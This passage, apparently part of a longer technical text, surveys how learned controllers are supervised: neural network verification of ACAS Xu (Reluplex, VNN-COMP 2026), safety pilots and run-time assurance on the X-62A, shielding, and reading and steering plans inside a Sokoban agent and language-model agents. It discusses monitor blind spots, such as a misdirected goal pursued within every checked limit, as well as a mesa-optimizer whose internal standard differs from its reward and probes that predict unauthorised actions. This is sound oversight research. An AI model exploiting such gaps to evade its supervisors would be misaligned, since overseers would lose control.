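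ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe its table for horizontal manoeuvres. The system has five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a turn to the left or right at a weak rate of 1.5 degrees per second or a strong rate of 3. Seven quantities describe the situation:

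- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the intruder's bearing
- the intruder's heading
- the speed of each aircraft (two quantities)
- the time until they lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

A grid over these quantities has 120 million points, each with five scores. The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes, and it still took up more than 2 gigabytes after engineers removed grid points where the scores varied smoothly. Older certified aircraft computers can't hold that much, though they could hold something under 120 megabytes. Certifying new computers is slow and expensive.

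Julian and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the table's scores. It took up 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table's size. With ordinary training, which minimises the average squared error, the network matched only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories, because the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores and a small error can swap them. The researchers then gave heavier penalties to errors that lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's, and the match rose to 90–94%. Over the whole grid, the network disagreed with the table at about 2% of points.

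Despite these disagreements, the probability of a near mid-air collision in 1.5 million simulated encounters was lower with the network (1.27 in 10,000) than with the table (1.55 in 10,000). Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's scores varying continuously between grid points, whereas the table uses the scores of the nearest point. But the network took fifty times as long to compute an advisory, so they split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories. Only one network runs at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

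The first set of small networks was less safe than the table, with 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters against 1.47 for an updated table. This was partly because of a hand-written penalty in the table, which lowered the score of "clear of conflict" while two aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet. The penalty switched on abruptly, and the networks smoothed out the sudden change. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and used ordinary code to apply it to the networks' output.

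The networks were also harder to correct than the table. Designers tune the table by adding small costs while the system runs, for example to stop a strong turn from ending too early. These costs had much less effect on the networks, because the training penalty had widened the gap between the best advisory and the runner-up. The researchers therefore had to retrain the networks with the adjusted advisories as the target.

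In ten million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.45 near-collisions per 10,000. That is about 21 fewer in total than the table had, a difference that chance could explain. The networks also gave fewer alerts, but they reversed the direction of their advice in 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table.

The table's one remaining advantage is that a computer could in principle list the advisory for each of its 120 million grid points, which would cover every input because the table always uses the nearest point. No such list is possible for a network, which accepts any real numbers within its input range. Simulation tests individual inputs, so it could miss a wrong advisory between them.

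### How Reluplex proves a property

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, developed a way to check every input in a range at once. They first state the desired property as bounds on the network's inputs and outputs. One property concerns an intruder coming almost head-on:

- It is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away.
- Its bearing is within 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees, of straight ahead.
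- Its heading is nearly opposite to the drone's own.
- The drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

For all such inputs, "clear of conflict" must not receive the lowest score, which in these networks is the best. The Reluplex algorithm searches for an input within the bounds that violates this property. If none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

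Each unit in the network adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z, then outputs z if z is positive (the unit is active) or 0 otherwise (the unit is inactive). This choice is the only nonlinear step, so once every unit has been assigned to one of the two cases, the whole network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for such problems, can then find a solution or show that there is none.

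A network with two units is small enough to check by hand. Let its only input x be the intruder's bearing, from −1 on the left, through 0 straight ahead, to 1 on the right. The units and the output are

h₁ = max(0, 2x + 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x)

y = h₁ + h₂ − 1.

Here y is the score for "clear of conflict" minus the score for "turn". Since the lower score wins, the network advises a turn whenever y is above 0. The property to prove is that y is above 0 for every x from −1 to 1, so any x in that range with y at or below 0 would be a counterexample.

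A rough estimate doesn't settle the matter. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 3, so y lies somewhere between −1 and 5. This estimate allows both units to output 0 at once, which may be impossible. Splitting each unit into its two cases gives four combinations:

- If both units are active, x lies between −½ and ½, and y = (2x + 1) + (1 − 2x) − 1 = 1.
- If only the first is active, x is at least ½, and y = 2x, which is at least 1.
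- If only the second is active, x is at most −½, and y = −2x, which is at least 1.
- If neither is active, x must be both at most −½ and at least ½, which is impossible.

None of the four contains an exception, so the network always advises a turn.

Two units give four combinations, but the 300 units in one of the collision-avoidance networks give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Reluplex saves time by avoiding most of the splits. If the question about the small network covers only intruders on the right, with x from 0 to 1, then 2x + 1 is at least 1, so the first unit is always active and needs no split. In the real networks, splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to show that the others needed no split.

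Reluplex also delays splitting. It begins with trial values that may violate the rule max(0, z) and repairs them one at a time, splitting a unit only after five repairs. In one small example, two units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. Reluplex checks whether an x between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5. It sets the output to 0.5 and then works backwards, changing the first unit's output, that unit's z and finally x to 0.5. All the values are now consistent, so it has found a solution without splitting either unit.

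### What the first proofs covered

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties on the 45 networks. Some properties applied to most of the networks and others to only one, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 checks, found an exception in 36 and ran out of time in 5. In the table, "Clear" means "clear of conflict", and each time is the total for all the networks in that row.

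| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 4.6 days |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying away: never "clear" | 42 | proved | 3.5 hours |
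| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 2.1 days |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
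| 10. Intruder far away, after "strong left": "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

The violations of property 2 were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can score worst during a turn even if the intruder is far away. The property was a poor description of what the engineers wanted. The violation of property 8 was a real fault, because the network did not match the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

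These results were a large advance in 2017. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Given up to four hours for each of eight simpler questions about the collision-avoidance networks, the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. However, it used ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed, and although Katz and colleagues checked that rounding errors stayed small, they could not guarantee that the errors never affected an answer.

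### Network verification in 2026

The same networks are now a routine test for verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The collision-avoidance benchmark had 186 checks, including the first four properties on all 45 networks, with a time limit of 116 seconds per check. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, settled all 186. The property was proved in 139 checks and violated in 47. α,β-CROWN took between 1.5 and 2.4 seconds on each of the first ten checks.

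The leading tools use graphics processors to pass upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer. Where the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tools split the problem and try again. The process resembles the hand-worked example, but the tools work on many subproblems at once.

The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 checks, and α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as a collision-avoidance network, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the classifier's properties.

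Those 18 properties are narrow. Each covers one picture and holds if small changes to certain pixels do not change the label. Proofs that cover every state of a control system within set limits are a better model for supervising a sub-routine, but they still involve much smaller networks. One benchmark tests whether a controller that starts in a safe state will always stay in one. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and its systems have two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 checks, whereas the best tool on a deliberately hard set of image classifiers settled only 38 of 60.

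The verification tools make mistakes. In the main track, eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that Ladner and colleagues counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 such answers, partly because of a late programming error, and the winner gave one. A claimed violation is easy to check by running the network on the offending input, but a claimed proof is harder to check. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties in a benchmark of small vision transformers, while the next-best tool reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases where they could find a violation, so there was little chance of catching a false proof. In the long term, the organisers aim to make every tool produce a proof that another program can check.

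This matters more as AI systems begin to write the tools. Two researchers used the coding agent Claude Code for two months to build Vibecheck, which came second and gave no incorrect answers in the main track.

### What a proof leaves open

A correct proof covers only the properties that someone thought to specify. In 2026 the competition added 50 checks of whether the collision-avoidance networks were monotonic, meaning roughly that an output moves in only one direction as an input grows. Four tools found violations in all 50 checks. The violations may be harmless, since nobody trained the networks to be monotonic, but the original ten properties did not rule them out.

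The ten properties together also do not prove that the aircraft will stay apart, because each one concerns a single advisory given in response to a single observation. Whether a series of advisories prevents a collision also depends on how both aircraft move, how quickly the drone turns and how accurate its sensors are. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an existing analysis of flight paths, but did not do so.

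A proof also applies only to the exact weights checked, so it provides no assurance about a retrained network. Suppose retraining changes the first unit of the two-unit network from max(0, 2x + 1) to max(0, 2x − 0.5). For an intruder slightly to the right, at x = 0.25, the first unit now outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.5, so y is −0.5 and the network reports "clear of conflict".

After retraining a network to fix property 8, engineers would therefore have to repeat every other check on it. The original checks took about ten days of computing. Under the 2026 limits, the whole benchmark takes at most six hours, so engineers can repeat it after each round of training. They could not do this for a controller if nobody can express its desired behaviour as bounds on a few numbers.

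### Learned agents in a fighter jet

Air combat is closer to that kind of problem. Engineers can write down a minimum altitude or a minimum distance to another aircraft, but a good turn against an opponent who is also turning is much harder to specify. For the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, the US Air Force relied on testing and on people who could take over.

Learned agents first flew the X-62A in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DARPA is the US military's research agency, and ACE was its air combat programme. Four developers supplied different agents, which flew over several days. The opponents and weapons were simulated, so a mistake could endanger the X-62A but not an opposing pilot. A safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong. DARPA reported no major problems, but the agents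 behaved somewhat differently than they had in simulation.

In 2023 the agents flew against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and added attacks later. In the nose-to-nose engagements, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The safety pilots had a switch that could disengage the AI without relying on it, but they never had to use the switch during the dogfights.

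This is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with identical software, having no takeovers would be compatible with a true takeover rate of up to about 13% of flights. But the software changed by nearly 5,000 lines per flight on average, so the early flights are weaker evidence about the later versions. The statement also covers only the pilots' switch, but the aircraft can restrict an agent automatically too. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) describes it following AI commands within limits set by its users. Kohler does not report what the automatic limits were in 2023 or how often they took effect.

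A safety pilot also has very little time to react. If the two jets were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they would close 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, and the pilot would have about that long to notice a turn, judge it wrong and take over. The pilot can help more by stopping an engagement when it first starts to look unusual.

The demonstrations continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*. In May of that year, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, 2024). In April 2026, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights (D'Urso, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026). A fault in the sensor could therefore mislead the agent.

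The Air Force's work is no longer limited to this one experimental aircraft. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet. The conversion kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot can use a switch to change between human and AI control. People remain in the cockpit to monitor the agent, but the programme also aims to let pilots direct teams of uncrewed aircraft, which will have no one aboard to take over.

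### A simple controller that can take over

Run-time assurance automates the safety pilot's role. A program checks the aircraft's state while the main controller is running and overrides it before it can break a safety rule. A common design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has nothing to do with the simplex method in Reluplex. It has three parts:

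- The main controller performs the task. It may be a learned network that nobody has verified.
- The fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. It only has to keep the aircraft safe.
- The switching logic decides which of the two is in control.

At each check, the switching logic tests whether the fallback could still keep the aircraft safe if the main controller had control until the next check. If it could, the main controller continues; otherwise, the fallback takes over. The switching logic doesn't need to predict everything the main controller might do. In the options framework, it is a hand-written stopping rule for a learned policy.

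Many American fighter jets have a system that works on this principle, although the main controller is usually a human pilot. The system compares the aircraft's path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control, flies the aircraft away from the ground, and then hands control back.

A simplified calculation shows how the logic could set its threshold. Suppose a learned agent has put a jet into a dive at a descent rate of 200 metres per second. The fallback needs half a second to level the wings, and the jet drops 100 metres in that time. The fallback can then slow the descent by 40 metres per second every second, so the jet drops another 200² / (2 × 40) = 500 metres before it stops descending. If the logic checks ten times per second, the jet may fall 20 metres between checks. Adding 50 metres for errors in the terrain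 map gives a threshold of 670 metres above the ground.

The safety argument depends on the fallback, the switching logic and the aircraft's physical limits, but not on the agent's weights. This helps a supervisor because developers can retrain the agent every night without repeating the proof, as long as the aircraft and the safety rule stay the same. But with Reluplex, each new set of weights needs a new check.

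Takeovers limit the agent's performance. In the example, an agent that could safely pull out of the dive in 500 metres cannot use the last 170 metres before it would have to pull out. If engineers can only guarantee that the fallback will slow the descent by 30 metres per second every second, the threshold rises to about 840 metres. Better guarantees about the fallback therefore give the agent more freedom. Each takeover also interrupts the task, and if the logic returns control too soon, the agent may dive again and trigger another. Designers usually require a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking it away, which leaves the agent without control for longer.

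Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. A shield uses a model of the environment to identify actions that could leave the agent unable to avoid a forbidden state. It blocks those actions and either substitutes a safe one or lets the agent choose again. It can also protect an agent during training, when the agent would otherwise try dangerous actions to find out what they do. But an agent that has always trained behind a shield may never learn that a dive is dangerous, and may dive if someone removes the shield. As with Orseau and Armstrong's interrupted warehouse robot, the result depends on how the learning algorithm treats replaced actions.

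Both methods depend on a correct description of the danger. If the terrain map omits a new radio mast, the fallback will not pull the aircraft up to avoid it, and a faulty altimeter can make the switching logic act too late. The fallback can also cause harm, for example by climbing away from a hill into the path of another aircraft. Engineers must decide in advance which fallback takes priority if a separate one for collision avoidance orders a descent at the same moment.

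Run-time assurance also can't detect a wrong goal that the agent pursues safely. Suppose an intercept agent had learned to follow the strongest heat source, because in training that was always the target. If an airliner gave off more heat than the target, the agent could turn smoothly, stay well above the ground, keep the required distance and intercept the airliner. The switching logic would not intervene, because the agent would have stayed within every limit it checks.

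## A puzzle-playing network whose plans can be read and changed

A supervisor who could see in advance that the intercept agent was going to chase an airliner could stop it from starting. Researchers can do something similar with one neural network that learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban. They can read much of its route before it moves and can often make it take a different one.

### The game and the network

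In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playing area.

A hand-written Sokoban program typically has a model of the rules to predict the result of each move, and a search procedure that tries out sequences of moves in the model. A programmer can print the sequence it chooses. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network for which nobody had written either part. It was trained model-free, meaning that it learned from reward without an explicit model of the game. The reward was +1 for pushing a box onto a target, +10 for finishing, −1 for pushing a box off a target and −0.01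 for every step. After 250 million steps of practice, the network solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen.

The network is recurrent, so it carries activations from one move to the next. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called an internal tick. A layer updates each square mainly from that square and its eight neighbours, so detailed information about a distant wall takes several updates to reach a square.

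The agent's behaviour suggested planning. Like earlier networks of this design, it solved more levels if researchers first made it stand still for a few steps. But a network might benefit from the delay without planning, so Bush and colleagues looked at the agent's activations.

### Reading the route

They guessed that a planner for this game would keep track of two things about each square:

- the direction of the agent's next step onto the square
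- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill it in only after a game had ended. They trained linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000.

The simplest probe reads the 32 numbers, g, at one square in one layer. For each of the five possible values k, the probe has 32 weights w_k, and it picks the value with the highest score w_k · g. That takes only 160 weights, so the probe has little capacity to work out a route itself.

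Most squares have the value "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, which penalises misses and false alarms for each of the five values separately and then averages the results. A perfect probe scores 1. In the second layer, probes given a single square's activations scored 0.93 for box pushes and 0.86 for the agent's steps. Baseline probes given only what was on the square, such as a wall or a box, scored 0.25 and 0.23. Adding the contents of the eight surrounding squares raised the baseline scores to 0.52 and 0.46.

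When the decoded values are drawn on the board as arrows, they tend to form paths from particular boxes to particular targets. These pairings are sub-goals that nobody gave the agent. The paths often form in the first few steps of a game, with several growing at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.

The decoded plans also improve with time. In 1,000 games, the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately in all three layers. The agent received no new information about the board, so the improvement came from further computation.

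### A level where the first plan is wrong

In one level that Bush and colleagues built by hand, the agent stands below a box, and directly above the box is a target. That target is also the only entrance to a corridor 14 squares long, with a second box and a second target at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box up onto the target, it earns an immediate point but blocks the corridor and can never reach the second box.

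The researchers held the agent still for five steps and decoded its route after each one:

1. At first, the arrows show the agent stepping up and pushing the box onto the target. Without the delay, the agent does exactly this and fails.
2. Over the next few steps, a line of arrows grows backwards from the far end of the corridor towards the entrance.
3. The line reaches the entrance, so the route now requires the agent to walk over the target square. The arrow on the first box changes, and the agent now plans to push the box to the right, out of the way.
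4. The agent starts moving, clears the entrance and solves the level.

The agent needs longer delays for longer corridors. In sets of 80 such levels, it solved at least half of those with two-square corridors without any delay, but needed a three-step delay to solve half of those with 14-square corridors. A search that advances a few squares at a time should show this pattern.

A person watching the arrows could have seen the mistake before the agent made it, but only if they knew that blocking the corridor loses the level.

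### Changing the route

To find out whether the network uses what the probes read, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights to the activations at a chosen square:

g′ = g + w_k.

The probe's score for value k then rises from w_k · g to w_k · g + |w_k|², so the probe is more likely to output "never" or "left" there. The agent changes its behavior only if the rest of the network uses the same direction in the activations.

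The researchers tested this in 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and in 200 where it could push one box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short way. At every step, they added the "never" weights to squares on the short route. They also added a direction at the start of the long route until the agent had followed it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

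| Layer changed | Agent redirected | With random vectors | Box redirected | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied greatly between random vectors, so their averages are rough. Even so, the third-layer results leave little doubt that the probes found something the network uses. The decoded arrows also changed to the long route, which suggests that the intervention altered the plan rather than merely pushing the agent off course.

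The same method can help the agent. Bush and colleagues built 200 more corridor levels, none of which the agent solved without a delay. Adding a single arrow, at the corridor's entrance or on the box in front of it, could make the agent solve levels it would otherwise have lost. But the right place to intervene was hard to predict. In the second layer, an arrow sending the agent into the corridor worked well, while an arrow moving the box aside did no better than a random vector. In the third layer, the box arrow was more effective. A weak vector had little effect, and one that was too strong disrupted the network.

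### How the network extends and abandons a route

Probes show the plan but not how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of this process in another network of the same design. They could read the plan without probes. Each of the 32 numbers at a square belongs to a channel, a grid of activations covering the whole board. In a "box right" channel, a strong activation on a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

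The researchers inspected all 96 channels across the three layers. They labelled 59 as path channels, of which 20 track boxes, 10 track the agent and 29 combine several directions. Another eight hold the next action, and eight mostly mark targets. The researchers could not interpret the remaining 21.

The network builds a route from short pieces, which start when some of its weights activate path channels on squares near boxes and targets. Small grids of weights called plan extension kernels then lengthen these pieces. If "box right" is active on one square, a forward kernel activates it on the next square to the right, while a backward kernel extends a route from the target towards the box. The kernels that extend a route straight ahead are stronger than those that turn it, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. If two routes leave the same square, the channels for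 the two directions suppress each other and only the stronger one stays active.

The same kernels also remove bad routes. Walls produce negative activations, and when a path runs into a wall, the kernels carry these activations back along the path. In one 20-by-20 level, a route growing back from the target went straight on at a fork and later hit a wall. Negative values spread back towards the fork, the failed branch weakened, and another branch grew until it met the route coming from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

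They repeated this test on 512 levels. In channels that hold moves more than about ten steps away, forcing the values to be positive prevented the pruning in 85.1% of cases. In channels for nearer moves, it did so in only 48.9%, probably because negative values have other uses there.

This network tends to find short routes only because they join up sooner, whereas a hand-written route planner would usually compare the lengths of the finished routes. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network off with two routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and one 7, each missing two squares. It chose the longer route. The training reward had penalised every step, so the network's internal standard differed from the one its designers set. On this basis, the researchers describe the network as a real example of the mesa-optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues had predicted, though the mismatch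 is harmless in Sokoban.

### Testing the explanation

Taufeeque and colleagues checked their labels by erasing what a channel had stored from earlier steps and letting the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. When they erased only 37 random path channels, to match the size of the other group, the rate still fell by 41.3%. Most of the stored plan is therefore in the path channels, but the 10.5% loss means the other channels also matter.

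They then tried to make the agent take a different next action, using 10,000 moves from recorded games:

| Activations changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, final stage | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, earlier stage | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |

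The next-action channels scored highest, but their scores are the least informative about planning because these channels feed almost directly into the agent's choice of move. Changing them is closer to choosing the move directly than to changing the plan. The agent's own path channels scored poorly partly because the test included moves when the agent was pushing a box, and these channels affect its moves only when it isn't. The probes did worse than the channels because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the route. These scores are for single moves, so they aren't comparable with the rates at which Bush and colleagues redirected the agent through a whole level.

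Understanding the kernels also let the researchers repair a failure. The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, counting the outer walls, and on a 40-by-40 board its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. Scaling up the weights that maintain and extend the plan let the network solve a 40-by-40 level. The main text of "Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels" gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network getting stuck in a loop at 1.4.

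A simplified calculation shows why small changes in the factor matter. Suppose an activation keeps 85% of its strength each time the route grows by a square. After 30 squares, less than 1% remains. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 changes 0.85 to 1.02, so the signal no longer fades. Multiplying by 1.4 changes it to 1.19, so any signal grows until the network's built-in limits cap it, including signals from routes the network should abandon. In the experiment, the overscaled network could no longer backtrack, and its activations became chaotic.

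Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four other networks they trained separately, so the mechanism isn't an accident of one training run. But their account doesn't explain how the agent decides to leave one box and work on another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its route for no apparent reason.

### What a supervisor could do with a readable plan

A supervisor could use these findings to act on a plan before the agent carries it out. Suppose one square of the board were off limits. A few lines of ordinary code could check the decoded route after every tick and hold the agent still if the route crossed that square. The code could then add the "never" weights there and wait for a new route. Unlike the aircraft's switching logic, this check would respond to the agent's planned route. The parts needed for such a check exist, but neither study tested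 one.

This intervention would control the agent more than correct it. Bush and colleagues had to add the "never" weights again at every step because the network's own weights did not change. Without the intervention, the agent would go back to the short route. Scaling the weights lasts, but it affects every route the network draws.

The readings are not reliable enough for the check to be a safeguard on its own. Decoded plans often contain a wrong or missing arrow, though these errors are usually minor and disappear a few steps later. Even a probe that was right on 99% of squares, with independent errors, would get all 64 squares right only about 53% of the time. The check would miss a forbidden push if the arrow for that push were missing from the decoded plan.

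The plan can also be out of date. The agent observes the board at every step, and when Bush and colleagues added a wall across its route, it found another way in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it ignored the shortcut in two of five examples. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching.

A supervisor also has to know what to look for. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores an ordered list of its next ten actions, but probes for that list did only slightly better than probes given the raw board. A team that had tried only this idea might have concluded that the agent had no plan. The successful guess was easy to make because the game is played on a grid and the network has a matching set of activations for every square. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a network of a different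 design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan this way.

### Attempts in larger agents

The closest attempt so far with a language model uses a similar task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion parameters, navigate mazes written as text. A small trained decoder predicted the model's moves from its activations. Using activations from after the model had finished reasoning, the decoder got the next move right 66.5% of the time. It got all of the first five moves right at most 7.3% of the time, using activations from before the reasoning. Guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain some information about the route, but far too little for a supervisor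 to rely on.

The model's map of the maze was also harder to read than the Sokoban network's board. A non-linear probe identified about 70% of the cells, compared with 39% for a linear one. The rough map still helped explain mistakes, since on average 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded one. This could help a supervisor tell whether an agent has a wrong map or a wrong goal.

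Changing the route was harder still. Arghal and colleagues copied activations into the model from mazes where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's choice of move changed only when they did this in every layer at once. Copying into one layer, at the positions where their probes had read the map, had no effect.

A language-model agent may not store a lasting plan in its activations. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) followed a model through 80 simulated household tasks after it had written out a plan. The plan's trace in the activations was about a quarter as strong at the second action as at the first. The Sokoban network, by contrast, holds some moves in its channels for dozens of steps. If the trace fades this quickly, a supervisor would need to read it again before each action, or read the written plan instead.

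Reading future events from a network's activations may not show that the network is planning. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cautions that information about later events may simply help a model with its current prediction. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), on robots that follow spoken or written commands, sets a stricter test. If the activations encode a mug's height, raising that value should make the arm move as it would if the mug were higher. The Sokoban interventions come close to meeting this standard, since the agent went on to solve the whole level by the new route.

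Researchers can nevertheless influence what larger agents do next. In one household task in *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), adding a vector to a language model's activations reduced the number of steps the agent took from 33 to 14. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that models represent their upcoming behaviour separately from behaviour already visible in the text, and that intervening on the representation of upcoming behaviour works better.

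A supervisor may also be able to manage without knowing an agent's whole route, by predicting only whether the agent is about to do something unauthorised. In *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026), a linear readout of a language-model agent's activations predicted this with a score of 0.94, against 0.5 for chance, although monitors that read the agent's written plan did about as well.

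## Sub-routines found inside a sequence model

The Sokoban network learned to plan because solving levels earned it reward. A network can also acquire sub-goals by imitation, even if they aren't marked in its training data. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) showed this with sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence, as a language model predicts the next word. They trained the models on recordings of other agents' behaviour, found sub-goals in the models' activations, and built a second network to switch between those sub-goals.

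### Recordings without goals

In both of the study's settings, an agent must visit coloured cells in a particular order, and stepping on the wrong colour ends the attempt. The first is a seven-by-seven grid with eight colours and four walls, where the agent moves one cell at a time. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant crosses a four-by-four arena with four colours and one wall. The robot's controller sets the torque on eight joints, so reaching a single cell takes many actions.

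The researchers built the tasks from reusable sub-goals. In the grid world, the colours form four fixed pairs, and each sub-goal is to visit the two colours of a pair in order. Each of the 16 training tasks is a sequence of three pairs. For the robot, each colour is a sub-goal, and each training task has three.

The researchers recorded what expert agents observed and did while performing these tasks. The recordings contained no rewards, task descriptions or markers of where one sub-goal ended and the next began. The models only had to predict the expert's next action and, as a secondary objective, its next observation. But an expert heading for blue moves differently over the next ten steps from one heading for red, so a model that infers the destination can predict the actions better.

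The researchers then tested the models on longer tasks. The grid-world test has six pairs in a row, and no training task contains any of its transitions from one pair to the next.

### Reading a sub-goal and steering towards it

Kobayashi and colleagues trained linear probes to read the expert's current sub-goal from the grid-world model's activations. Accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the model's six layers, compared with about 25% for guessing among four sub-goals. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because the first steps towards red may also lead towards green. The probe assigned more probability to the correct sub-goal as the expert's moves made its destination clearer.

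To test whether the model could use this information to act, the researchers added a linear controller at one layer:

e ← e + Ue.

Here e is the list of 256 activations at that layer, and U is a matrix of weights that turns them into 256 changes. With only two activations, for example, U might add half of the first to the second, changing (2, 1) to (2, 2) but (−2, 1) to (−2, 0). The same controller can therefore make different changes in different situations, whereas the Sokoban interventions added a fixed vector.

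The researchers trained one controller for each sub-goal, using the true sub-goals as labels, without changing the model's own weights. When they activated the controllers in the order a new task required, the model completed the task with a high success rate. The model still took in every new observation and chose every action, so it pursued each sub-goal in a closed loop.

Probes could read the sub-goal in layers from the middle of the model to the last, but controllers worked best near the middle. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that a model needs several layers to turn a sub-goal into a specific action. Near the output, a probe can still find the sub-goal, but a change to it has few layers left in which to affect the next step. A supervisor who applied a correction where the probe was most accurate might therefore achieve very little.

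### The same gap in language models

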